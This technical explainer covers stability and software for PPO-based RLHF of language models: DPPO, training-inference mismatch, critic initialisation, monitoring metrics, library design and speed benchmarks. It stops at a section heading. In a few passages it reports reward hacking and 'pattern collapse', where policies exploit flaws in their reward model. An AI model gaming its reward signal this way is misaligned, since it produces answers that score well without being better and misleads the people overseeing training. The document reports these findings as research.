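TRPO's cap comes from a theorem that guarantees improvement as long as the new policy stays close enough to the old one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models:

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

Here T is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, and D is the largest change in the policy's next-token probabilities at any point in an answer. This change is measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and answers have up to 1,000 tokens, a D of only 0.001 makes the subtracted term about 2, which is the whole range of the reward. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for long answers, so PPO's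 stability has to be tested experimentally.

PPO also doesn't measure total variation. Total variation equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might have chosen, where ρ is the probability ratio. Clipping checks |ρ − 1| only for the one token that the policy did choose. Qi and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, most of them very improbable:

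| Token's probability | Ratio | Does PPO clip it at ε = 0.2? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 |
| Falls from 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, but only the first triggers clipping. Clipping also can't limit how far a token's probability rises if it is already above 0.83, because a 20% increase would take it past 1.

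Qi and colleagues' replacement, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's rule that a token stops contributing only if it is already moving in the favoured direction. It changes the test for having moved too far:

ignore the token if |π(y_t) − π_old(y_t)| > δ

With δ = 0.15, this rule allows the first change in the table and blocks the second. Another version measures the change with KL divergence. Tracking the 20 most probable tokens as well made no significant difference.

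DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better results in five large experiments on mathematics. But in four of them, the version with the rule above used δ = 0.2. At that setting, the rule is never stricter than PPO's clipping when a token's probability falls, because a 20% fall can't lower a probability by more than 0.2. When a token's probability rises, the rule is stricter only in a narrow range of probabilities. That version's gains must therefore have come almost entirely from letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens change more, rather than from stopping large falls.

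Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which made training much more efficient. Clipping most often affected tokens such as numbers, mathematical symbols and words like "Wait" and "Since", which matter in a chain of reasoning. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but the policy's answers then lost their variety and the reward dropped.

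The researchers also tested DPPO with a learned reward, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024. In one run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a public set of prompts and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of open-ended answers:

| Model | Reward at step 150 | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.39% | 3,147 |
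| GRPO | 36.70 | 77.05% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 80.90% | 2,003 |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.27 and GRPO's 45.24, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking, and therefore reported results from step 150. A better limit on updates made the optimiser more effective but did not remove the need to stop early. None of these experiments used a critic, so they test PPO's clipping rather than the complete algorithm.

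### When the generating and training software disagree

Most large training systems use one program, called an inference engine, to generate answers quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they can give the same token different probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to differences in low-level code, the order in which numbers are added, and numerical precision. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through, and this affects every later layer.

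The gap between the training and inference engines' token probabilities is small on average but can be large for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest difference in a token's probability could reach 1.0, meaning that one engine gave the token a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

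When the inference and training engines assign different probabilities to the same token, clipping is affected, because it depends on the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The old probability can be the value the inference engine recorded when it chose the token, or a value recomputed with the training engine. Many open-source tools recompute it. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, as it would if the engines agreed, so it doesn't show the disagreement.

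Qi and colleagues tested the consequences on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods with no limit on updates collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models. A method with PPO-style clipping against recomputed probabilities also collapsed. DPPO stayed stable with the recorded probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones.

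They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep a method with no limit on updates from collapsing. Blocking updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more because its answer had scored badly was enough, and these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A drop of 0.5 at least halves the probability, so the ratio of new to old probability is 0.5 or less, and ordinary clipping would catch every such case if it used the recorded probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence for PPO's basic idea of limiting updates. It also suggests that which old probabilities are used can matter more for collapse than whether the limit is on ratios or differences.

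A common correction multiplies each token's gradient by the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's. Yu and colleagues show that the same difference in odds between the engines has a much larger effect on this correction factor when the model is unsure about the token. For example, suppose the training engine gives a token three times the odds that the inference engine does. If the training engine's probability is 0.5, the factor is 2, but if it is 0.99, the factor is only 1.02. On one trained mixture-of-experts model, a few extreme factors made the theoretical limit on the gradient's error more than 20 times as large as it was without the correction.

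Developers often cap the factor, but results differ. In Qi and colleagues' test, capping the ratio at 3 made training collapse sooner. They suspect that the cap weakened the signal from improbable tokens. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident:

maximum factor = 1 + λ · (1 − p)

Here p is the training engine's probability for the token, and λ is a constant the developer chooses. This λ is unrelated to the one in PPO's advantage estimates. This gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself, by using a more precise number format or by making the training engine send each token through the same sub-networks as the inference engine did.

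*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is only a numerical fault. It describes the mismatch as growing with gradient noise and as the model changes during training, and finds that lowering the learning rate limits it. This fits Qi and colleagues' observation that the mismatch stayed low in stable runs and grew in runs that later collapsed.

Most of this research uses verifiable rewards and no critic. RLHF software with separate engines has the same mismatch, but short RLHF runs may give it less time to grow.

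### Whether the critic steadies learning

An accurate critic reduces noise, but a new critic's errors can push the policy in a consistent wrong direction.

Suppose that all answers have 200 tokens and that the critic's predictions are 5 points too low at every token. This is realistic for a critic copied from a reward model, whose scores for unfinished answers can be far too low. With λ = 0.95, the error adds 5 points to the last token's advantage, 0.38 to the advantage of the token 50 places earlier, and almost nothing to the first token's. The software then subtracts the average advantage, which the error has raised by 0.5, so the last token's advantage ends up 4.5 points too high and the early tokens' advantages 0.5 too low. Training then favours the ends of answers over their beginnings, whatever they contain. With λ = 1, the error adds 5 points to every token's advantage, and subtracting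 the average removes it.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues compared several ways of starting the critic in runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Starting from the reward model and starting from the SFT model led to similar final results. Training the critic alone first, until its prediction error was close to zero, made the run more stable. They concluded that early fluctuations occur because the critic is still learning and the policy has no consistent direction. They recommend this preliminary training instead of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

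Huang and colleagues are more positive about starting the critic from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this greatly improved the first updates and reduced the policy's drift over training. The two views are compatible, since a better starting point can help early on without changing the final result. Lambert lists fragile initialisation of the critic among PPO's drawbacks, and Qi and colleagues say that training the critic takes a lot of compute and is often noisy. The critic steadies learning once it predicts well, but until then it is another possible cause of instability.

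### Whether known settings carry over

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance studied which of PPO's many optional additions mattered for language models. They called stable RLHF training "a puzzle". They trained mainly on Chinese data, with 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness.

With a basic version of PPO, the training loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, a form of over-optimisation that Zheng and colleagues call "pattern collapse". The signs of it were instead a sharp change in KL divergence from the reference model, longer answers and lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so the fall means that the policy was assigning higher probability to its own answers.

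Limiting extreme rewards or advantages helped only for a time, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation didn't help. The KL penalty made the biggest difference to long runs. Anthropic had seen little effect from it a year earlier, but Zheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, 50 times Anthropic's, which may explain the disagreement. Skipping supervised fine-tuning ruined the policy's language ability.

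They combined the most useful additions in a version called PPO-max:

- normalise the rewards using their past mean and variance, and limit extreme values
- subtract a KL penalty
- start the critic from the reward model and train it alone first
- limit the overall size of the gradient and how far the critic's values can move
- keep only a small store of past answers
- mix in pretraining text

PPO-max trained for 10,000 steps without trouble. On English prompts about harmlessness, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5%; the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. The researchers caution that they aimed for stability more than for the best final policy, and that stable training doesn't guarantee the best policy. Their result is evidence only that PPO is stable with half a dozen additions.

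Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, from 2024, is a better test of repeatability. OpenAI had searched for good settings separately at each stage. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, at three model sizes and with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries:

| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on held-out choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Result after PPO |
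|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% | In two runs, GPT-3.5 preferred under 20% of summaries to human-written ones |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | Best model preferred to human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time |

The two failed runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They also reached higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, so PPO had succeeded in increasing the reward it was trained on. The reward model at that size agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, and may have contributed more to the failures than PPO did. Even so, the same settings worked well at two sizes and failed in half the runs at the third.

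The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, and some that look trivial change the model's behaviour. For example, programmers often also use the end-of-answer marker as padding. The software then ignores the real end markers during supervised fine-tuning, so the model never learns to stop. Another detail, which is optional, is dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research on games and robots which found that much of PPO's apparent advantage may come from small code changes like these.

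More recent experiments are also mixed. The PPO runs in the RewardBench 2 study gave similar results with many reward models built on the policy's own base model. Qi and colleagues used the same GRPO settings, including the clip range, on two versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. GRPO improved the base version, though more slowly than DPPO did. Training collapsed on the version that Qwen's developers had already trained to reason. In another test of the base version, GRPO's results varied noticeably with the upper clipping limit, while DPPO's changed little across the thresholds tested.

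The weakest part of the case for PPO is the evidence that training settings carry over from one setup to another. A published recipe is a good starting point for a similar model, task and codebase, but anyone who changes one of these has to check the result again.

### What practitioners watch during a run

Because the reward and the loss can both look healthy in a bad run, practitioners track several other measurements. The ranges below are mostly Lambert's, who describes them as illustrative:

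| Measurement | Healthy | Bad reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises gradually to between 2 and 5 | Shoots above 10 | The policy is drifting too fast |
| | | Stays at 0 | The policy is barely learning |
| Average probability ratio | Near 1 | Far from 1, such as 2 or 0.1 | Updates are too large |
| | | Stuck at 1 over several updates | The software may be using old probabilities as current ones |
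| Share of tokens clipped | 5–30% | 0% | Clipping is doing nothing |
| | | Above 50% | The policy is changing too fast |
| Answer length | Stable or slightly rising | Keeps growing | The policy may be exploiting a bias towards length |
| Entropy | Falls slowly | Drops to 0 | The policy gives nearly the same answer every time |
| Critic's loss | Falls | Doesn't fall | The critic isn't learning |

These thresholds depend on the set-up. Some software sums the KL divergence over the tokens in each answer and some averages it, which can change the figure a hundredfold. A KL divergence near zero isn't always bad, since Zheng and colleagues found that RLHF could clearly improve answers while the divergence barely changed. With only one update per batch, a ratio of 1 and no clipping are normal.

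Answer length is also an ambiguous sign of instability. *Beyond Precision* treats a sudden surge in average answer length as an early warning of collapse and lowers the learning rate in response. But in most of Qi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, answers also grew longer in the stable runs, because the policy was learning to reason at greater length. Entropy can be too high as well as too low. In Qi and colleagues' large experiments, GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit consistently led to excessive entropy, and its final scores were lower than DPPO's.

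When separate engines handle generation and training, developers also need to log the gap between the probabilities the two engines assign to the same tokens. The largest gap in each batch is useful as well as the average, because the average can stay small even when the probabilities of a few tokens differ completely.

Lambert also recommends testing checkpoints on held-out benchmarks and reading samples of the output. A few samples would have been enough to reveal the problem in Huang and colleagues' two failed runs, because the policy had begun to leave out the spaces between words.

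## How the software runs the four models

PPO with a reward model runs four models, while supervised fine-tuning runs one and repeats one kind of computation. The software trains the policy and the critic, uses the reference and reward models only for scoring, and also generates the answers with the policy. These jobs load the hardware differently and depend on each other's results, so much of the engineering in RLHF software goes into dividing the GPUs between them.

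### Why generation needs its own engine

A model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, but it needs a separate pass to write each token. In every pass, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights. An NVIDIA A100 reads roughly 2 terabytes a second, so it needs at least about 8 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, however fast its arithmetic is. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) estimated that generation was only about 20% of the computation in their setup, yet it took most of the time when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

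Writing many answers at once is faster, because the software then reads the weights once per step for the whole batch instead of once for each answer. But each unfinished answer needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier tokens at every step. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. OpenRLHF's example command allows 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 1,024 for the answer, so a full-length prompt and answer need 0.27 GB together. The command's batch of 1,024 answers would need up to 275 GB if the software wrote them all at once.

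Inference engines such as vLLM manage this memory. vLLM hands out the cache in small blocks and starts a new answer as soon as another finishes. Generation is much slower without a cache. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the verl library, found that NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, which lacked a cache at the time, spent up to 81.2% of each round generating answers.

Training and generation also work best with different ways of splitting a model across GPUs. Training stores much more than the weights, so it helps to split the model into many pieces. Generation runs faster with fewer pieces and more copies, because the GPUs that share a copy must exchange data for every token. Sheng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter policy that was split across eight GPUs for training. Generation took 60.3% less time when they used more copies, each split across two GPUs, than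 when they kept the eight-way split.

### Memory for four 8-billion-parameter models

A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training also needs its gradients and the optimiser's data. A common setup uses 2 bytes for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps, which makes 16 bytes per parameter. For four models of 8 billion parameters each, that gives:

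| Model | Bytes per parameter | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 128 GB | – |
| Reference model | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB | 160 GB |

Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, saves 128 GB, or 44% of the total. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source libraries, puts the saving at about half the memory on the training GPUs. This estimate agrees with the table if we leave out the two frozen models.

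These totals are estimates that assume training updates every parameter, all four models are the same size, and the software keeps one copy of each. They leave out activations (the intermediate results of a training pass), the key-value cache, and any second copy of the policy for generation. A second copy would add 16 GB. Storing each gradient value in 4 bytes instead of 2, as Sheng and colleagues did, would raise the total to 320 GB.

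Other choices save more memory than dropping the critic does. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat examples pair a large policy with a reward model of only 350 million parameters. With a critic and reward model of that size, the four models would need about 150 GB, less than a full-size setup without a critic. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Hugging Face says this reduces the number of trained parameters by more than 99%. If the policy and critic each trained 1% of their parameters, the four models would need about 67 GB, not counting memory for activations and generation, and would fit on a single 80 GB GPU on that basis.

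### One program for everything: TRL

In TRL, Hugging Face's library, the PPO trainer is a single Python object. The user passes it the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, and it carries out each step of the loop in turn. When training uses several GPUs, each GPU runs its own copy of the program. Hugging Face suggests adding DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 3 when memory runs short. Stage 3 divides the weights, gradients and optimiser data among the GPUs and collects each piece when a calculation needs it.

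The design is easy to follow because the program reads much like the pseudocode for PPO. Griggs and Moritz (2025) say that TRL defines fewer internal interfaces than some other libraries, which makes it simpler but harder to adapt. The company behind the Ray scheduler published their comparison, *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*.

TRL is also slow at generation. Hugging Face's documentation index for the library, *TRL*, lists vLLM support for the GRPO trainer but not for the PPO trainer, which it marks as experimental, so PPO users generate answers with the ordinary model code. Even with vLLM, the GRPO trainer waits for every answer in a batch before it starts to train, and Hugging Face acknowledges that this leaves GPUs underused.

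### Separate GPUs for each model: OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF originally gave each model its own GPUs. Ray, a scheduler for programs that run on many machines, starts the models and passes data between them. vLLM generates the answers, and DeepSpeed trains the policy and the critic. In a 2024 speed test with 7-billion-parameter models, Hu and colleagues gave four GPUs to the policy, four to the critic, two each to the reference and reward models, and four to vLLM.

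The models then don't have to share memory, so each can use larger batches. But vLLM has to hold a second copy of the policy, which must receive the new weights after every update. In the test, sending them took 4 of the 471 seconds needed to process 1,024 prompts, and 112 of 4,489 seconds with 70-billion-parameter models.

Idle hardware is a much bigger problem. Sheng and colleagues point out that only the policy runs during generation. In the 7-billion-parameter test, generation took 263 of the 471 seconds, so 12 of the 16 GPUs were idle for more than half the time.

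The current version of OpenRLHF can still separate the models, but its main PPO example puts all of them on the same eight GPUs. The estimated 288 GB, divided evenly, is 36 GB per GPU. The example also lets vLLM use half of each GPU's memory, which is 40 GB on an 80 GB GPU, so only 4 GB would remain for activations. The example therefore turns on two sleep options, which let vLLM release its memory during training and DeepSpeed release its memory during generation.

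### One controller and a policy that changes layout: verl

ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong developed verl to make it easier to change the algorithm and the placement of models. In the older systems that Sheng and colleagues examined, each model ran its own program, and the programs needed matching instructions to send and receive data. Changing one model's role therefore meant editing the other models' programs. In verl, a single controller program calls the models in order, while each model manages its own GPUs. The main PPO loop takes eight lines of code, and a variant with an additional model for safety takes five more.

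verl keeps the policy on the same GPUs for training and generation and rearranges its weights in between. Suppose that four GPUs each hold a quarter of the policy during training, and that generation works best with two copies, each split between two GPUs. The obvious arrangement puts one copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the other on GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model, but the quarter it already holds belongs to the first half. It has to fetch everything it needs and also keep its old quarter for the next training step.

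verl instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4. GPUs 1 and 2 each take the first half of the model, and GPUs 3 and 4 each take the second. Every GPU already has half of what it needs and fetches only one more quarter, which is 4 GB for an 8-billion-parameter policy. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, verl switched between training and generation 55.2% faster than the older systems on average, saving 11.7 seconds each time.

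A single controller can become a bottleneck if a lot of data passes through it. In *WeChat-YATT*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a case at Tencent in which 1,024 samples with 32 high-resolution images each would use about 768 GB of the controller's memory. Their library divides the work among several controllers. Text takes up far less space, so this is unlikely to be a problem when training an ordinary chat model.

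The best placement of the models depends on the size of the cluster. Sheng and colleagues compared several placements within verl, keeping the rest of the software the same. With 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all the models on the same GPUs was fastest. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, separate placement was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models. At that scale, a fixed batch is too small to keep every GPU busy if the models share all the GPUs and run one at a time.

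Sharing GPUs takes time, because the software has to move models in and out of GPU memory. Wu and colleagues put this at between 20 seconds and a minute for a 32-billion-parameter model, which matters little when generation and training take tens of minutes. OpenRLHF and verl began with opposite approaches to placing the models, but Wu and colleagues note that the open-source versions of both now put all the models on the same GPUs.

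### DeepSpeed-Chat and NVIDIA's tools

Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023, when few teams outside the large laboratories could run RLHF. One script took a pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. Its Hybrid Engine switched the policy between a training mode and a generation mode on the same GPUs, an idea that verl later refined.

Yao and colleagues advertised training a 13-billion-parameter model in nine hours for under $300 on eight A100 GPUs. According to a footnote headed "Very Important Details", those figures cover only the PPO stage, with one pass over about 132,000 prompts, each with a 256-token answer. The examples also used the 350-million-parameter reward model, which avoided much of the memory problem.

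DeepSpeed-Chat has since become much less prominent. Hu and colleagues had to fix bugs in it before its Hybrid Engine would run Llama 2 for their 2024 test. Griggs and Moritz chose ten libraries for their 2025 comparison, partly for recent activity, and DeepSpeed-Chat wasn't among them. But OpenRLHF still trains with the underlying DeepSpeed library, as do five of the sixteen libraries in Hugging Face's survey. OpenRLHF now also offers a newer backend, Molt, for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

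NVIDIA has moved from NeMo-Aligner to a newer library, NeMo RL. In 2025, Griggs and Moritz listed GRPO but not PPO among its algorithms, but NeMo RL now has PPO with a critic, as NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* explains. The policy, the critic and vLLM share the same GPUs, and NeMo RL moves models to the computer's main memory when they aren't in use. The default example rewards correct answers to math problems and sets the KL penalty to zero, so a developer who wants RLHF has to add a reward model and a penalty.

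### Measured speeds

Most published speed comparisons come from the developers of one of the libraries being compared, and their own library always wins:

| Who ran the test | Task and hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat's developers, 2023 | PPO on 8 A100s | 6 to 19 times faster than Colossal-AI, 1.4 to 10.5 times faster than a Hugging Face setup |
| OpenRLHF's developers, 2024 | PPO with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 16 or 32 A800s | 1.8 to 2.5 times faster than DeepSpeed-Chat |
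| verl's developers, 2024 | PPO with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 128 A100s | On average 3.67 times faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times faster than OpenRLHF and 12.52 times faster than NeMo-Aligner |
| OpenRLHF's developers, 2025 | GRPO on school mathematics problems | 3.1 times faster than TRL |
| OpenRLHF's developers, 2025 | DAPO with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8 H200s | 1.22 to 1.68 times faster than verl |

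Test settings can unintentionally favour one system. In verl's test, Sheng and colleagues forced all answers to the same length, 1,024 tokens, so no system lost time waiting for a few long ones. They also turned off the option to keep optimiser data in the computer's main memory, while Hu and colleagues had turned it on for every model in their test. The 2024 results come from early versions of all these libraries, so they are weak evidence of which is fastest today.

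The comparison between OpenRLHF and verl is the most recent in the table, but it doesn't test RLHF. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues used DAPO, a method without a critic, and verifiable rewards instead of a reward model. They measured the time per training step for OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and verl 0.4.0 at four maximum answer lengths. The columns for each length below show verl's time divided by OpenRLHF's:

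| Model size | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | Average in the paper | Average recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 7 billion | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| 14 billion | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.39 |

The paper describes its averages as geometric means of these ratios, but they are too high. Its average for the largest model, 1.68, is higher than any of the four ratios behind it. OpenRLHF was faster in every case, but by an average of 15% to 39% rather than the paper's 22% to 68%.

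The same paper has another weak comparison. It reports that OpenRLHF ran PPO 3.6 times faster than DeepSpeed-Chat, taking 236.8 seconds instead of 855.09. The DeepSpeed-Chat time matches the one in the 2024 paper to a hundredth of a second, so the researchers probably compared a new version of their own software with an old run of DeepSpeed-Chat.

OpenRLHF's often-repeated figure that generation takes 80% of the time comes from a 2024 profile of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on A100 GPUs. In the same paper's speed tests with vLLM, generation took 47% to 61% of the time, depending on model size. According to the 2025 version, generation often takes over 90%, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer. The share depends on the length of the answers and the quality of the inference engine, so measuring it first helps a team decide what to speed up.

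### Generating and training at the same time

All the designs so far can run synchronously, with generation and training taking turns. Every batch then comes from the latest policy, but one slow answer can hold up everything else.

How much this matters depends mainly on answer length. Hugging Face's survey estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU needs about 3 minutes to generate 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each. For a 32-billion-parameter model and answers of 32,000 tokens, the estimate is 3.7 hours on one GPU, or about 28 minutes on eight. Lengths also vary more in reasoning tasks, where answers to a single prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Chat answers are usually much shorter, so ordinary RLHF has less to gain from removing the wait.

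Asynchronous training removes idle time by running generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. Finished answers go into a queue, the training software takes batches from it, and the inference engine receives new weights from time to time. In the simplest version, the inference engine generates the next batch while the software trains on the current one, so the answers come from weights that are one update old. A longer queue reduces idle time, but the answers then come from older weights.

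#### Sending the new weights

Most libraries send new weights directly from GPU to GPU. According to Hugging Face, this typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, while verl takes about 20 milliseconds by grouping many small transfers into larger ones. With LoRA, the software can send only the added matrices, typically about 50 MB, which takes less than a millisecond. A system built for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, takes 16 to 17 seconds across 256 GPUs.

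Libraries differ more in how they handle half-written answers when new weights arrive. Some wait for the answers to finish. Others interrupt them, save the tokens written so far and continue with the new weights. ServiceNow's PipelineRL replaces the weights between two tokens, with a pause of a few milliseconds, so the old policy may write the start of an answer and the new policy the rest. The software can still train on such an answer if it recorded each token's probability when it was generated.

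#### Stale rollouts

A rollout is stale if the policy has changed since it generated the rollout. PPO's probability ratio can correct for some of the difference between the old and current policies. But in asynchronous training, many ratios differ from 1 before the first update on a batch, so clipping may exclude some tokens from even the first update.

Libraries limit staleness in several ways, and many combine them. NVIDIA's NeMo RL labels each rollout with the version of the policy that generated it and discards those that are too old, which is simple but wastes the computation that produced them. Others limit the length of the queue. The Allen Institute for AI's open-instruct allows rollouts to be one update behind by default and eight in its production runs. A third approach keeps stale rollouts but weights them by the probability ratio, usually with a cap. The weighting makes the gradient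 noisier. OpenRLHF, which has supported asynchronous training since May 2025, can ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a chosen range, such as 0.5 to 5.

The research on training stability found that separate engines can also compute different probabilities from the same weights, and staleness adds to the difference.

Engineers disagree about whether the extra speed is worth these complications. Hugging Face calls asynchronous training the dominant approach for large-scale post-training, but its survey covered only libraries built for asynchronous training. Griggs and Moritz warn that this approach may destabilise learning, and Wu and colleagues report that many engineers at Tencent find it an additional mental burden. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier studies in which stale data made training less stable or the final model worse.

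Wei and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the waste while keeping training synchronous. Their system predicts the length of each answer from earlier rounds, groups prompts with similar predicted lengths, and releases GPUs as soon as a group finishes. It also processes each prompt only once when the policy writes several answers to it. In one GRPO test with four answers per prompt, processing the same prompts repeatedly had taken about 22% of the GPU time. In their own tests, which used 16 GPUs and a simulated larger cluster, training was up to 1.35 times faster than with the best existing system and cost up to 44.8% less.

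## Why the tools are considered stable and easy to adopt

Software is stable if code that uses it still works after an update. It is easy to adopt if a newcomer can get a working run with little hardware, code and expertise. Neither property depends on whether PPO training is stable, so a library can keep the same interface for years even while its users' training runs collapse.

Hugging Face's TRL has the strongest case for being called stable and easy to adopt, because it has a written policy on breaking changes and can run on a single GPU. The case is much weaker for RLHF with PPO, because the policy doesn't protect TRL's PPO trainer and the hardware requirements rise quickly with model size.

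### The case for easy adoption

In its introduction to TRL 1.11, Hugging Face trains a reward model with two imports and three statements. The first statement downloads a public preference dataset, the second passes it to a trainer along with the name of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the third starts the training. The example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same form. Users can also start SFT or DPO with one terminal command, without writing any Python.

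Much of the preparation is downloading models and datasets, which TRL fetches from Hugging Face's site by name. For PPO on Reddit summaries, Hugging Face points to a fine-tuned starting model, a trained reward model and a set of prompts, so a newcomer can skip the first two stages of RLHF.

The documentation also explains all 17 numbers that the PPO trainer logs. Some are easy to confuse, such as the KL figure that compares the policy with the reference model and the one that compares it with the policy before the latest update. By default, the trainer also prints sample answers with their scores ten times during a run, which makes it easier to spot a policy that earns high scores for bad text.

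Newcomers still learn this version of the method. *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Zhou, 2026), an O'Reilly tutorial from October, covers SFT, reward model training and PPO.

TRL is also widely used. It gets 3 million downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of its first major version. The library offers more than 75 training methods, and the popular fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl build on it.

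### Hugging Face's test of its PPO code

To check that its PPO trainer works, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. It took the starting model and the reward model from Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's work, and set the training command to generate a million summaries. The trained model's summaries won 64.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, while the starting model's won 33.0%. The comparisons were presumably with human-written summaries, as in Huang and colleagues' work.

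This is good evidence that the code can improve a model, but weaker evidence that a newcomer's run will succeed, because the documentation reports one trained model on one task. Two of the four runs that Huang and colleagues did at this size failed, and Hugging Face's result doesn't show how often its code would fail the same way.

The test also has little to do with chat. Summaries are short, and the reward model came from the same project and model family as the policy. A team that wants a better chat assistant has to change the prompts, the reward model and the maximum answer length, and the test covers none of these changes.

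### What TRL 1.0 promises

Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 at the end of March 2026, more than six years after its first code was written. Until then, a renamed argument or a changed default in TRL could break Unsloth and Axolotl. Hugging Face now promises semantic versioning for the stable part of the library, which means an update to that part may break existing code only when the first part of the version number changes, as from 1.14 to 2.0.

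The promise covers the trainers for SFT, reward models, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning method without a critic. Two of the three stages of RLHF therefore have a stable interface, but the PPO trainer is in the experimental part of the library. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, any release can change or remove experimental code without warning, even one that otherwise only fixes bugs. The maintainers may not fix bugs in this code, and they advise against relying on it in production.

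These terms matter because TRL is updated often. By 10 September 2026, it had reached version 1.14, about one feature release every twelve days since version 1.0. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) uses version 1.14 for a new way of running GRPO across several machines. Code that uses the stable trainers should keep working after each update, but a team using PPO has to check its code every time.

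Even for the stable trainers, the promise of stability covers the interface and doesn't guarantee that a run will give the same results. Hugging Face also writes that "no post-training library is really stable yet".

### How the PPO trainer has changed

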